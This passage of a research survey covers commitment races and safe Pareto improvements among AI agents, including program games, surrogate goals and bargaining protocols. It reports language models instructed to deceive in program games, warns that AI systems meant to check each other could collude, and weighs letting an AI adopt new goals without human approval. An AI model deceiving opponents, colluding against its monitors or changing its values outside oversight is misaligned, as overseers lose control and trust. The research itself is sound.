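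Friendly could promise not to demand more just because Clippy has joined. But Clippy would have to verify what Friendly would have demanded if Clippy had not joined, which is harder than checking an ordinary commitment. DiGiovanni suspects Clippy is too confident, but says this needs a separate argument. Safe Pareto improvements, a family of proposals covered in a later section, also face the problem of getting both sides to take part.

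### Is the race easy to solve?

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a 2025 post about artificial superintelligence (ASI), argued that agents don't need to hurry to commit. It considers superintelligences in distant parts of the universe that learn of each other's commitments by simulating each other. An agent's only deadlines are to commit before it looks at the other side's commitment and before its own reasoning becomes too elaborate for the other side to simulate. According to the post, neither deadline is urgent, so both agents can think carefully and then commit to something close to an even split.

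They may still ask for slightly too much. In the post's example, each commits to taking 51 percent of a pie. Each destroys whatever the other holds above 49 percent, plus another half a percent for every 1 percent its own share falls below 51. They end up with 47 percent each.

The additional punishment is meant to discourage reckless demands. Without it, an agent could ask for 70 percent at no risk, since it would get 70 if the other side asked for only 30 and would otherwise still keep 49. But the punishment also causes large losses when the two sides disagree widely. If both ask for the same share *D* (in percent, and more than 50), each ends up with 200 − 3*D*. If both ask for two thirds, they keep nothing. If both ask for 60 percent, each keeps only 20, so 60 percent of the pie is lost, whereas Yudkowsky's policy loses only a third when both sides think they deserve 60 percent. The 2025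 proposal therefore relies heavily on both sides guessing well, which the post predicts superintelligent agents will do but doesn't demonstrate.

The post's author soon became less confident, and in a note of 13 April 2025 put the chance that the solution works at 75 percent. The argument assumes that an agent can choose a commitment without accidentally imagining the other side so accurately that the other side's threats influence the choice. Three days later the author reported a "potentially fatal flaw" involving agents that make themselves unable to respond. The author still thought the solution might stop a small overlap between demands from turning into a disaster, which would be useful but would not support the claim in the post's title.

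### Agents that turn into rocks

If a rock had "I take 9 dollars" painted on it, refusing the remaining dollar would not change the demand, so an agent might try to become equally unresponsive. The 2025 post first answered that real rocks have no power, while an artificial one has a maker who responds to incentives. A commenter said more precisely that a refusal punishes the earlier decision to become a rock, rather than the rock that results.

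*Ultimatum Game* makes the same distinction. If someone designed a robot to reject anything under 9 dollars, you should offer it 9 at most 55 percent of the time. But you shouldn't turn down a field because it yields an "unfair" amount of grain. People seem to make a similar one, since they are far more likely to accept 2 dollars when the experimenter doesn't allow the proposer to offer more.

A commenter on Samin's post observed that anyone would swerve to avoid a boulder rolling towards their car, which gives agents a reason to look like boulders. This makes it difficult to tell the two apart. Samin replied that an agent should swerve unless doing so causes more boulders to come its way, in which case it should resist.

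Refusing unfair offers may gain an agent nothing if it can't tell which ones come from agents that committed to them. Suppose Ann receives 100 offers of 1 dollar. Ninety come from nature, and ten come from agents that have committed to offering only 1 dollar and would otherwise have offered 5. If she accepts everything, she gets 100 dollars. To deter the ten agents, she can accept only about 5/9 of all 1-dollar offers. She then gets about 50 dollars from nature and 50 from the deterred agents, the same total as before. If fewer than one in ten of the offers came from committed agents, she would do better by accepting everything, but that would give more agents a reason to commit.

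The 2025 post's author found a related flaw. An agent could make an exception to its policy of refusing and yield to any rock that became one before it could have known about the exception. Yielding to these rocks is profitable, and the exception can't have encouraged them to commit, since they couldn't have known about it. So an agent might still win by committing blindly, as long as it doesn't know that this is a winning strategy. The author suggested one possible escape but was unsure whether it works. Even a sophisticated mind may decide by simple rules that a cruder agent can foresee, in which case a policy of refusing could still deter that agent.

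### Rewarding fair play

Another approach is to reward honesty about one's policy. A participant in the discussion of Soto's post described two programs that play Chicken and can read each other's code. They first look for a joint plan that both regard as best overall, such as tossing a coin to decide who goes Straight. If they don't find one, each program limits its opponent's expected payoff to slightly less than the opponent would have got under the plan the program itself considers best. The opponent therefore does best by playing its part in that plan and making this easy to verify. An agent built like this benefits when others understand it and, like an updateless agent, has no reason to avoid learning about them.

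Soto agreed that designs like this could help in practice, since we know something about how real agents tend to think. But he saw no guarantee that sticking to one's own idea of fairness would persuade the other side to adopt it. Suppose Ann's program reserves its highest reward for opponents who accept an even split, and Ben's reserves it for those who grant him 7 dollars. Both can miss out on the reward even if they are completely open about their policies.

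## Can conditional commitments or a waiting period keep demands compatible?

Two fixed demands can clash because neither adjusts to the other. A conditional commitment might adjust automatically, because its content depends on what others do or have committed to. A waiting period might instead give agents time to notice a clash and withdraw.

### Programs that read each other

In a program game, each player submits a computer program instead of choosing an action. Each program receives the other's code and then chooses an action for its owner. In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz defined a program equilibrium as a pair of programs where neither player could do better by submitting a different program.

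In the Prisoner's Dilemma from earlier, each player gets 5 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and a lone defector gets 6 while the other player gets 0. Suppose Ann and Ben both submit this program: "If the other program is the same as this one, cooperate. Otherwise, defect."

1. Each program finds that the other is identical and cooperates, so both players get 5.
2. If Ann submits any other program, Ben's program notices the difference and defects.
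3. Ann then gets 1 if her program defects and 0 if it cooperates, so she cannot gain by switching.

The same is true for Ben, so cooperation is an equilibrium. Two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium, as *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) points out.

These programs respond to each other's code rather than to each other's actions. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) shows why this matters with the example of two shops that each advertise a price of 500 dollars and promise to undercut any competitor by 50. No pair of prices is consistent with both advertisements. The problem disappears if each advertisement must name a definite price for every advertisement the other shop might publish.

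A program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself would defect if a single variable were renamed in the other program. Researchers have designed several more tolerant versions, including DupocBot ("Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation"), which Critch, Dennis and Russell described in 2022. DupocBot looks for a proof, up to some maximum length, that the other program will cooperate with it, and defects if it finds none. Critch and his colleagues showed that two copies of DupocBot cooperate if the maximum length is large enough, even though each has to prove that the other will find a proof.

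Another version, Caspar Oesterheld's ε-grounded FairBot, uses simulation. With a small probability ε, it cooperates without simulating. Otherwise, it simulates how the other program would play against it and copies that move. When two copies of the program meet, they start a chain of nested simulations, which ends when one copy cooperates without simulating. Every copy further up the chain then cooperates too. If ε is 1 percent, the chain has 100 steps on average. The drawback is that a player who always defects gets an average payoff of 1.05 instead of 1.

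### Which equilibrium?

A folk theorem shows that a very wide range of outcomes can be equilibria. The best-known ones are about repeated games, but Kalai and colleagues proved one for commitments in two-player games played only once. For any such game with finitely many actions, they construct a set of conditional commitments that can support every achievable outcome in which each player gets at least as much as she could secure against an opponent trying to minimize her payoff. Nobody has to commit, since each player can still choose an ordinary action.

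In Chicken, their construction works roughly as follows. Each driver submits a plan for both drivers, a random number and a fallback action. If the plans match, they carry out the plan, and the two numbers together settle any lottery in it, so neither driver can rig the result. If the plans differ, each takes their fallback action. The harshest fallback is going Straight, which leaves the other driver with 1 at best, so any plan that gives each driver at least 1 can be an equilibrium. Ann could get 3 and Ben 1, or the reverse, or they could toss a coin between those two outcomes for an average of 2 each. They could also agree to a lottery in which they crash half the time and both Swerve otherwise, for an average of 1 each.

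The theorem doesn't tell the drivers which plan to submit. If Ann submits the coin toss and Ben submits a plan to always go Straight, the plans don't match, so both go Straight and crash. Ann could instead Swerve without committing, which would give her 1 because Ben would fall back to Straight. Submitting the coin toss gives her 2 if Ben also submits it and 0 if he submits something else, so she should submit it only if she thinks Ben is more likely than not to do the same.

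Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their equilibria require a lot of coordination. They imagine a buyer and a seller in an office with a huge stock of contracts, where a sale goes through only if both sign the same one. The two would probably fail without talking, but will probably agree on a contract if they can talk first. Talking helps only if neither has already committed to a particular contract, though, and in a commitment race each wants to commit before the conversation starts.

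Even the Prisoner's Dilemma has this problem. In the discussion of Kokotajlo's post, one participant pointed out that a player could use a program to insist on a biased lottery. For example, Ben's program might cooperate 21 percent of the time if Ann's program always cooperates, and defect every time if it doesn't. By always cooperating, Ann would get 1.05 on average, slightly more than the 1 she gets if both defect, while Ben would get 5.79.

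A designer might narrow the choice by deciding which commitments to make available. In the preliminary draft *Commitment Design*, Xiong (2018) claims to prove that a suitable protocol can always achieve Pareto efficiency, meaning that no one can be made better off without making someone else worse off. That would rule out the lottery with crashes, but it would not settle who goes Straight, because giving Ann 3 and Ben 1 is efficient, and so is the reverse.

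### Revealing secrets on condition

Conflicts can also start because one side doesn't know how strong the other is. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2022) extends the folk theorem to players who have private information and can commit to revealing it only if the other side has made a suitable commitment.

Their main example is a dispute between two countries over territory. To give it numbers, suppose the territory is worth 100 and a war would cost each country 10. Country 2 would have a 70 percent chance of winning a war if its army is strong and a 30 percent chance if it is weak. Country 1 doesn't know which it is, but thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the army is strong.

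- A strong country 2 expects 60 from war, so it rejects any offer below 60. A weak one accepts 20.
- If country 1 offers 60, it keeps 40 for certain.
- If it offers 20, it keeps 80 when country 2 is weak and expects 20 from war when country 2 is strong. On average this is worth 44.

Country 1 therefore offers 20, and if country 2 is strong, they fight. Country 2 could avoid the war by letting inspectors see its army, but the inspectors would also discover a weak point that country 1 could attack. If country 2 would lose more from such an attack than it gains from the inspection, it will keep the inspectors out.

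Conditional disclosure solves this. Country 2 commits to admitting the inspectors only if country 1 has committed to leaving the weak point alone and to offering a share equal to country 2's chance of winning. A strong country 2 then gets 70 instead of 60, and country 1 gets 30 instead of 20. Country 1's average payoff, calculated before it knows the army's strength, also rises from 44 to 46.

The condition matters only because the inspectors can't check the army without also finding the weak point. If they could, a strong country would invite them, and refusing would reveal weakness. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that AI systems may face the same problem, since an AI system that shares its source code to prove one thing about itself may expose much else.

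They also describe a program based on ε-grounded FairBot that implements conditional disclosure. It has to prevent other programs from detecting whether they are in a simulation, because a program that detected this could cooperate in the simulation and defect in the real game.

The method removes one cause of war, but the countries must still agree on a division. When country 2 is strong, both countries prefer any offer between 60 and 80 to fighting. Country 1 would like to commit to 60, and country 2 would like to commit to 80.

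### Experiments with software agents

Recent experiments suggest that software can learn to use conditional commitments. Zhu and colleagues trained agents that each tried to maximise only their own score. In every round, each agent proposed an action for itself, saw the other proposals, and decided whether to commit. The proposals became binding only if everyone committed. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, these agents learned to propose and accept mutual cooperation, and to reject the deal if the other agent proposed to defect. Agents trained without commitments learned to defect. In a game about paying into a common fund, with groups of up to 10, the agents that could commit accepted the joint plan more than 99 percent of the time.

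Mutual defection was still an equilibrium, so the researchers added a training penalty for proposals that left anyone worse off than with no deal. The design also made a commitment race impossible, because no agent could bind itself before seeing the others' proposals.

Language models can play program games by writing the programs. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) began by testing whether models understand such code. A model read one of 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and predicted whether the program would cooperate for 10 rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 percent of the time when the programs' names were hidden and 84 percent when every name in the code was scrambled. Programs that use randomness were harder to predict.

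The researchers then had copies of another model, Kimi K2, write programs to play against each other. Each match had 10 stages, and after each stage the players could read their opponent's last program and write a new one. The researchers told some players only to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deception or exploitation, and some to deceive where it helped. They ran each pairing 10 times.

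Players of every type generally scored highest against the cooperative ones. The deceptive players tried to exploit their opponents most often but didn't do much better than them. In a simulated population where successful types spread, both cooperation and deception could be stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In a more complicated game about collecting coins, the players told only to maximise their payoff took over.

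The programs examined each other's code most in the first stage and much less afterwards. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, many came to rely on simple rules that reciprocated the opponent's earlier moves. So the cooperation in this experiment may have come more from repetition than from reading code.

Real agents may also be unable to read each other's code completely. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) proposes using language models as approximate interpreters of other agents' policies. Duclaux and colleagues simulated Prisoner's Dilemmas in which each program has only partial information about the other. More information increased both the amount of cooperation possible in equilibrium and the amount that emerged as successful programs spread. Duclaux and colleagues see this partly as a danger, because AI systems meant to check each other could use the same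 information to collude.

All these studies focus on games like the Prisoner's Dilemma, where equal cooperation is an obvious outcome to aim for. None tests whether agents with conditional commitments can avoid incompatible demands in a game like Chicken.

### Who chooses the exceptions?

An agent might avoid a hasty commitment by adding an exception for anything important it learns later. One reader of Kokotajlo's post argued that this removes the problem, because early commitments are dangerous only when they rest on mistaken beliefs about the world. An agent could commit to a demand "unless I find an agent with commitment X", even if it hasn't yet thought of X. Others would then have a reason to correct its mistakes. The reader thought people need rigid oaths only because they look for excuses, and superintelligent agents could reliably follow more complicated rules.

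Kokotajlo replied that a conditional commitment is still a commitment, and the agent has to decide which exceptions to include. Thinking of the right ones may take a long time. Meanwhile, the agent may realise that some opponent will threaten it whatever it does, and if it best-responds, it will add an exception for that opponent. Agents therefore still have a reason to settle their exceptions early, before they learn too much about each other.

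The two farms from earlier are dividing 10 units of water. The small farm wants an equal split, while the large farm's standard of fairness gives the large farm 6.67 units and the small farm 3.33. Suppose each farm can add an exception to its demand that says "unless the other farm has a different reasonable standard, in which case I will use theirs". The table lists the small farm's share first.

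| | Large farm adds the exception | Large farm does not |
|---|---|---|
| Small farm adds the exception | 3.33, 5 | 3.33, 6.67 |
| Small farm does not | 5, 5 | 0, 0 |

This has the same structure as Chicken. Each farm should leave out the exception if the other includes it, and include it if the other leaves it out. Either farm can prevent a conflict by including the exception, but each would prefer that the other do so.

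The reader answered that only people and badly built AI systems would make exceptions for bullies. An agent that takes only the closed box in Newcomb's problem, the reader said, would not make them. Kokotajlo pointed out that an agent following evidential decision theory takes only that box but would still give in. The reader then conceded that the argument needs something like an updateless agent, but said that exceptions at least don't make that agent's task harder. So exceptions are not a separate solution to the race.

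Another participant suggested committing to a procedure instead of a demand. When two agents meet, they would agree on a description of their situation and then apply a standard such as the Nash solution. They could keep learning about the world until they met. But they would still have to accept the same standards and the same way of agreeing on the facts. Kokotajlo also wondered how such an agent should treat a reasonable partner that rejects the procedure.

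The participant proposed letting the agent change its procedure if the other side gives good enough reasons. Kokotajlo liked this idea, provided that the part of the agent that judges those reasons doesn't give in to threats. That part should consider general principles and focal points, not which answer would bring the best results against this opponent.

The other side can also refuse to give an agent time to think. A car dealer might say that an offer expires if the buyer takes more than a moment to consider it. The buyer can then use only the exceptions she has already worked out.

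### Refusing to look

A commitment influences only those who know about it, as in Bagwell's argument that small errors in observation can destroy a leader's advantage. This is why one reader proposed the blindfold described earlier. If both drivers wear one, they play ordinary Chicken, without the extra crashes that the commitment stage caused in the earlier model.

The reader also suggested adding a scanner that beeps if the other driver swerves, so that a driver learns what her opponent does but not what he has committed to. Kokotajlo answered that a driver with the scanner would lose to an opponent who wears only a blindfold, because she can respond to him but he can't respond to her. The reader replied that leaving out the scanner helps the opponent only if she knows he has left it out.

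Kokotajlo then argued that refusing to look is itself a commitment. A blindfold stops a driver from seeing the other driver's commitments, but he can still see hers. If her beliefs favour going Straight and he sees the blindfold, he will Swerve, just as if she had thrown out the steering wheel.

Each driver would therefore like to be the only one wearing a blindfold. If each puts one on believing the other will probably Swerve, they crash.

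### A delay before commitments bind

The boomerang protocol is a proposal for letting agents take back hasty commitments. It needs a shared system for recording commitments, such as a blockchain or an international body. Its main rules are:

1. A commitment becomes binding only after a fixed delay.
2. Before the delay ends, its maker secretly decides whether to confirm or withdraw it, and lodges a coded version of the decision that she can't change later. She reveals the decision after the deadline.
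3. A decision may depend on someone else's decision only if the other commitment has an earlier deadline.

Suppose the delay is one minute and Ann commits to going Straight. One second later, Ben makes the same commitment before he has seen hers. In the proposal's version of Chicken, a crash costs each driver 100, a driver who Swerves loses 20, and a driver who goes Straight while the other Swerves gains 10. Ben was later, so he can make his decision depend on Ann's:

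| Ben's decision | If Ann confirms | If Ann withdraws |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm whatever Ann does | −100 | 10 |
| Withdraw if Ann confirms | −20 | 10 |

A plan to withdraw if Ann confirms is never worse for Ben, and it is much better if she does confirm. Ann can work this out, so she confirms, and Ben Swerves. They avoid the crash even if they didn't foresee that their commitments would conflict when they made them.

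A deadline could easily start another race. If agents could end the delay early, each would hurry to do so. If Ben could prove before the deadline that he had confirmed, Ann would have to withdraw. The protocol therefore fixes the length of the delay and keeps the decisions secret. Anyone who learns a decision early can cancel the commitment, so Ben would be foolish to show Ann his decision. Even submitting a decision quickly might suggest that he doesn't intend to withdraw, so the protocol also sets an earliest time for submitting one.

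An optional rule lets the drivers improve on the result. Ben might offer to stop his car, publicly admit that Ann is braver, and pay her 1 if she stops too. Ann would then get 11 instead of 10, and Ben would lose 1 instead of 20. Ann won't give up her position unless she knows that Ben will keep his word, so the rule lets her make her withdrawal conditional on Ben confirming his new offer, even though the offer's deadline comes later.

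The protocol makes the race much less dangerous but doesn't end it, because whoever records a commitment first still has the advantage. In the 10-dollar game, Ann could record a demand for 9 and leave Ben with 1, so the protocol doesn't guarantee a fair result.

The proposal also depends heavily on whoever runs the system. Everyone must accept the system's record of who committed first, and binding oneself elsewhere must be harder or less convincing. Otherwise Ben could still commit by throwing out his steering wheel. The proposal describes this as the hardest part. The hope is that agents will use the system because everyone else does, and the proposal suggests that they might also penalise those who commit in other ways. But penalising someone leaves the penaliser worse off, so each agent would prefer to leave it to the others.

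Ben could also get around the protocol by announcing that he will confirm, then paying a trusted agent to encode and submit that decision for him. Ann would believe the announcement because the agent is reliable, but she would never see the information she needs to cancel the commitment. Agents that bargain only by predicting each other couldn't use the protocol, because they have no shared clock or record.

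Kokotajlo has suggested a kind of waiting period that needs no enforcer. An agent could keep learning about the world and about bargaining, but put off thinking about what hostile agents might commit to until it has found a good way to bargain. This might work if most agents adopt the rule before they know much about each other. But an opponent that doesn't wait may make its demand before the agent is ready, and the agent will then have to decide whether to give in.

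## Can agents make conflict less costly without settling who gets what?

The remedies so far are meant to keep demands from clashing. Agents can also make the conflict less destructive when demands clash anyway. They can do this with a safe Pareto improvement, which changes a game so that every party ends up at least as well off as in the original game, however that game would have gone. The parties don't have to agree on what is fair or who would have won.

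### Replacing a war with something milder

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, introduced the idea with a story about two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that both want a desert with large oil reserves. Each parliament leaves the decision to a commission of experts and doesn't know how the commission will choose. The payoffs are those of a Chicken game, with war in place of the crash:

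| | Bobbesia demands | Bobbesia refrains |
|---|---|---|
| Aliceland demands | −3, −3 | 2, 0 |
| Aliceland refrains | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

In the mixed equilibrium, each commission demands the desert a quarter of the time, so the countries go to war in one case out of 16. Each country has an expected payoff of 0.75.

A country could also send its leader without an army. If both did this and demanded the desert, there would be no war and each would get 1. But a country without an army loses 5 to a country that has one, so normally both send armies.

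The parliaments can avoid the war by both instructing their commissions to leave the army at home and choose as if a clash would still mean a loss of 3. They might pay the commissioners on that basis. Each instruction applies only if the other parliament has given the same one. Otherwise, the commission sends the army and demands the desert.

The commissions face the same payoffs as before, so they should demand the desert just as often. They still clash in one case out of 16, but a clash now gives each country 1 instead of −3, so each country's expected payoff rises from 0.75 to 1.

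The parliaments don't need to know how often the commissions would clash, because whatever the odds, clashes become less harmful and the other outcomes keep their payoffs. This makes the improvement "safe". The formal definition requires each original player to get at least as much as in the original game with certainty, not just on average.

The argument needs two assumptions about the commissions:

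- They never choose an action if another one is better whatever the other side does, and removing such actions doesn't change what they choose.
- They play isomorphic games in the same way. Two games are isomorphic if you can turn one into the other by renaming the actions and rescaling each player's payoffs.

Oesterheld and Conitzer show that the assumptions are consistent by imagining that each commission owns a handbook with one version of every possible game. The commission removes the bad actions, finds the matching page and follows its advice.

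Real negotiators may consider more than payoffs. Schelling's focal points depend on names and context, and a commission might find it easier to back down from a diplomatic demand than from a military one. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that any context that matters should be part of the description of the game. This protects the assumption but means that fewer real disputes will count as equivalent. They also acknowledge that the method is hard to apply to some games. In Chicken, a driver may win admiration for risking a crash, so removing the risk could also remove the admiration.

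*Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) extends the framework to people who choose which game others will play, such as a designer comparing sets of rules that each allow several equilibria.

### Token games

The parliaments' plan works only if each side can check what the other's commission is trying to achieve, which is difficult when the decision takes place in someone's head. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) study commitments that others can check afterwards from the parties' actions, so that courts or concern for reputation could enforce them.

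In their example, melting ice has opened a seaway between two countries. Each can claim the disputed part with its navy or by announcement. Instead of acting immediately, each country writes "navy" or "announcement" on a piece of paper, and they reveal the papers together. They have already committed to a particular action or lottery for each combination:

| What the countries choose | Original payoffs | Payoffs with papers |
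|---|---|---|
| Both choose announcement | 2, 2 | 3.2, 3.2 |
| One chooses navy, the other announcement | 5, 0 | 5, 2 |
| Both choose navy | −10, −10 | −4, −4 |

The better payoffs come from outcomes that the countries wouldn't normally reach. If one country gets the whole seaway, including the part in the other's territory, it gains 8 and the other loses 1. If only one country writes "navy", a lottery gives it the whole seaway with probability two thirds, and otherwise gives the whole seaway to the other country. The expected payoffs are 5 for the country that wrote "navy" and 2 for the other. If both write "navy", they toss a coin between war and joint control.

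Every original payoff *v* becomes 0.6*v* + 2, so the two games are isomorphic. (The paper prints −5.5 for two navies, but the formula gives −4.) In the mixed equilibrium of either game, each country chooses "navy" with probability 3/13, or about 23 percent.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld also ask how hard such improvements are to find. With papers and lotteries, a computer can quickly determine whether one exists. If the parties can only promise not to take certain actions, the problem is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that stays fast as games get larger. Oesterheld and Conitzer had found the same for their original setting. Even checking whether a particular set of promises works is as hard as deciding whether two networks have the same structure. But if all the parties can prove what they would have done and jointly commit to do something else, an improvement exists whenever the original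 game could end wastefully.

In later work, *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) add payments to a version of Chicken in which two drivers who crash get −9 each, two who Swerve get 3 each, and a driver who goes Straight alone gets 5 while the other gets 1. The drivers write down their moves. If both write "Straight", they both Swerve, but each pays 12 to an outsider. Each still ends up with −9, so they have the same reason as before to avoid both writing "Straight", even though nobody crashes.

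The outsider buys the right to these payments in advance. In the mixed equilibrium, both drivers write "Straight" in one case out of 36, so the right to receive 24 in that case is worth two thirds. If the outsider pays that much, each driver gains one third for certain. The outsider must not influence what the drivers write, and the drivers must not learn the price beforehand, because knowing it might change their beliefs about each other.

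### Surrogate goals

Sometimes one party can make conflict less harmful on its own. A surrogate goal is a new goal that an agent gives its successor to draw threats away from what the agent cares about. Suppose an AI system guards a company's records and a blackmailer threatens to destroy them. The company could build a successor that also has the goal of keeping a certain worthless file from being deleted. If the blackmailer threatens the file instead and carries out the threat, the company loses nothing of value.

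The blackmailer must be no worse off, or he will go back to threatening the records. Suppose he demands 10, and the system gives in to threats against the records 60 percent of the time. Destroying the records would cost him 2, and deleting the file would cost him 1. His expected gain is:

- 5.2 if he threatens the records (0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 2)
- 5.6 if he threatens the file and the system gives in 60 percent of the time
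- 4.5 if he threatens the file and the system gives in 50 percent of the time

With these figures, the system must give in to threats against the file at least 56.4 percent of the time. If the records are worth 50 to the company and the system still gives in 60 percent of the time, the company's expected loss falls from 26 to 6.

The Center on Long-Term Risk, a London research group that works on conflict between AI systems, discusses this condition in an April 2026 research agenda. The target should be as likely to concede to a surrogate threat as to an equally credible real one. It may have to be slightly more willing to concede to the surrogate threat, to compensate for the threatener's doubts about whether the target cares about the surrogate. But too much compensation would make threats more profitable and could attract more of them.

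Improvements by one party can also work where nobody makes threats. In one of Oesterheld and Conitzer's examples, two robots share a resource, and their owners disagree about which project matters more. The first robot has an incentive to steal the resource, so the second controls access tightly, which slows both down. The first owner can commit her robot not to steal, and to weigh the two projects as it would have before. The second robot can then relax its controls. Each owner's payoff rises by at least 1 whichever projects the robots choose, so the owners don't have to settle their disagreement.

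### Disagreement about which improvement to adopt

A game may have several safe improvements that favour different parties. Oesterheld and Conitzer imagine another replacement for war between Aliceland and Bobbesia, in which Aliceland peacefully annexes the desert whenever both demand it. Aliceland prefers this replacement, while Bobbesia prefers the original one. If each insists on its favourite, they still risk war.

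An agent could accept any improvement the other side proposes, since all of them avoid the war, but an agent that always does this gives up any say over how to divide the gains. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) tested several methods on tens of thousands of random two-player games. Token games with payments between the players produced improvements much more often than earlier methods, but the players' favourite improvements tended to conflict more, because payments can shift gains from one player to the other.

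*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) proposes a partial solution for programs that can read each other's code. A renegotiation program starts with an ordinary demand. If it meets another renegotiation program and their demands clash, each lists outcomes that are better for both than the clash. They choose an outcome on both lists. If there isn't one, the clash goes ahead.

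Suppose Ann's and Ben's assistants are arranging a meeting. The first slot is worth 3 to Ann and 1 to Ben, the second is worth 1 to Ann and 3 to Ben, and the third is worth 1 to each. If Ann's assistant insists on the first slot and Ben's insists on the second, there is no meeting and both get 0. Ann's assistant can safely offer the third slot as a fallback, because Ben would get no more from it than from accepting the first slot, so he has no reason to hold out for it.

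DiGiovanni and colleagues prove a general version of this. Under certain assumptions about the parties' beliefs, each party does at least as well by being willing to renegotiate up to a certain minimum as by refusing. That minimum gives each party the least it could get in any efficient outcome, which in these examples is what it would get by giving way completely. The parties may do better, but no stronger guarantee is possible, because some beliefs would lead them to stop at the minimum.

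How much this helps depends on how much worse conflict is than surrender. In the Chicken game used throughout, a driver who gives way gets 1, so the fallback would replace a crash worth 0 with an outcome worth 1 to each driver. In the 10-dollar game, a party that gives way completely gets nothing, so the guarantee is worthless.

### Bargaining harder when conflict is cheap

A safe Pareto improvement benefits everyone if they make the same demands as before, but they may demand more once conflict is less harmful. Suppose the drivers in Chicken know that a crash will give each of them 1 instead of 0. Going Straight is now as good as Swerving if the other driver goes Straight, and better if he Swerves. If both drivers reason this way, they always go Straight and get 1 each, less than the 1.5 they each expected when a crash gave them 0.

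The natural response is to take part only with parties that don't raise their demands because of it. The Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda distinguishes two ways to define this:

- *Participation independence* requires an agent to demand the same as it would have if the other side hadn't taken part.
- *Foreknowledge independence* requires it to demand the same as it would have if it had known in advance that the other side wouldn't take part.

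Suppose an agent demands 60 percent of a resource whether or not the other side takes part, but would have demanded only 50 percent if it had known beforehand that the other side would stay out. This agent meets the first standard but not the second. If the other side does stay out, the higher demand makes conflict more likely than if the agent had never counted on a safe improvement. The agenda leaves open whether agents need to meet the stricter standard.

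Both standards depend on what an agent would have done in a situation that didn't arise, which is as hard to verify here as it was for Clippy and Friendly. DiGiovanni and colleagues avoid this difficulty by assuming that each side can tell from the other's code what it would have done.

Surrogate goals might be easier to check, because others may only need to verify that the agent has given its successor the new goal and will let the successor make all the decisions. However, the order in which the agent adds the goal and decides how tough to be seems to matter. If the company in the blackmail example decides how tough to be before adding the goal, it can be reckless, because losing the file won't hurt it. If it adds the goal first, the system that decides how tough to be will care about losing the file.

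The agenda also reports a flaw in one of the 2024 algorithms. The program offers its fallback to any program of the same type, however aggressively the other renegotiates, so the other has little to lose by pushing harder. Making the offer conditional on the other program's restraint appears to fix this, but the group hasn't yet formally confirmed the fix.

Agents that refuse to take part could also be a problem. The 2024 results assume that these agents won't bargain harder against participants, on the grounds that doing so would forfeit the fallback and so be pointless. But an agent that fears being exploited may avoid studying its opponents closely and instead respond to a crude sign, such as whether they use these programs at all. It might then see every participant as an easy target and bargain harder against them.

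Oesterheld has raised the further doubt that an improvement on one default way of playing may not be better than every alternative. In the desert dispute, a parliament that prefers the joint instruction to the default might still prefer some third plan to both.

### Does this end the race?

Safe improvements of this kind are designed to preserve the structure of the original game, including the advantage of committing first. Suppose each crash gave both drivers 1 in the earlier model of Chicken with a commitment stage. If they behaved as before, each driver's expected payoff would rise from 1.2 to 1.6, but they would still clash 40 percent of the time. A driver who committed while the other waited would still get 3, and the other would still get 1. The improvement makes clashes less harmful, but it doesn't help the driver who gives way or remove the incentive to commit first.

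The timing of commitments may also affect whether agents adopt an improvement. The 2024 results assume that the parties commit independently. The Center on Long-Term Risk says that, in its unpublished work, the core argument seems to hold without this assumption, but it still wants to check what happens when one agent can influence the others by announcing its commitment first.

*Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* calls safe Pareto improvements the closest candidate for something that makes bargaining problems go away as AI systems become more capable, but "not a slam dunk". DiGiovanni still thinks the most promising approach to commitment races is to put robust measures of this kind in place before it is too late, and mostly leave the choice of bargaining strategy to smarter AI systems. That choice can be left until later because a safe Pareto improvement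 doesn't require anyone to decide now how much to demand. More capable systems might find better ways to bargain, but they couldn't undo a binding commitment that an earlier system had made.

Developers could also block these measures by accident. The agenda gives the example of a company that forbids its AI system from changing its values without human approval. If a war left no humans to ask, the system couldn't adopt a surrogate goal. The agenda suggests allowing surrogate goals when the system cannot reach humans, and says this would probably add little risk. A company would have to consider this carefully, because the exception weakens a safeguard against systems changing their values for worse reasons.

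The group plans to test whether current models recommend irreversible commitments without considering safer alternatives, and to write advice for AI companies. It expects advanced AI systems to use safe improvements by default, but thinks the possible harm if they don't is large enough to justify making this more likely. It also warns that attempts to prevent hasty commitments could delay commitments that would make safe improvements possible.

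Adopting a safe improvement early is also an early commitment, but getting it wrong may do less harm than committing to the wrong demand. Two agents that commit to incompatible demands will fight, whereas two that adopt renegotiation programs with mismatched proposals fall back on their original strategies. They are then no worse off than without the programs, unless they had already demanded more because they expected conflict to be less harmful.

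## Does reputation stop the race or prolong it?

A safe improvement makes clashes less harmful but leaves the reward for committing first in place. Reputation might remove that reward, because an agent that gives in to one bully may attract others and so has a reason to resist. Kokotajlo acknowledged this possibility but doubted that reputation would always be strong enough.

Suppose Ann plays the ultimatum game against one proposer after another, and each hears how she answered the earlier ones. The first offers her 1 dollar out of 10. Refusing costs her 1 dollar, but if it persuades the next proposer to offer 5 instead of 1, she gains 4. So even a best-responder should refuse if she thinks the chance of persuading him is above one quarter. If a single refusal would influence ten later proposers in this way, any chance above one in forty would be enough.

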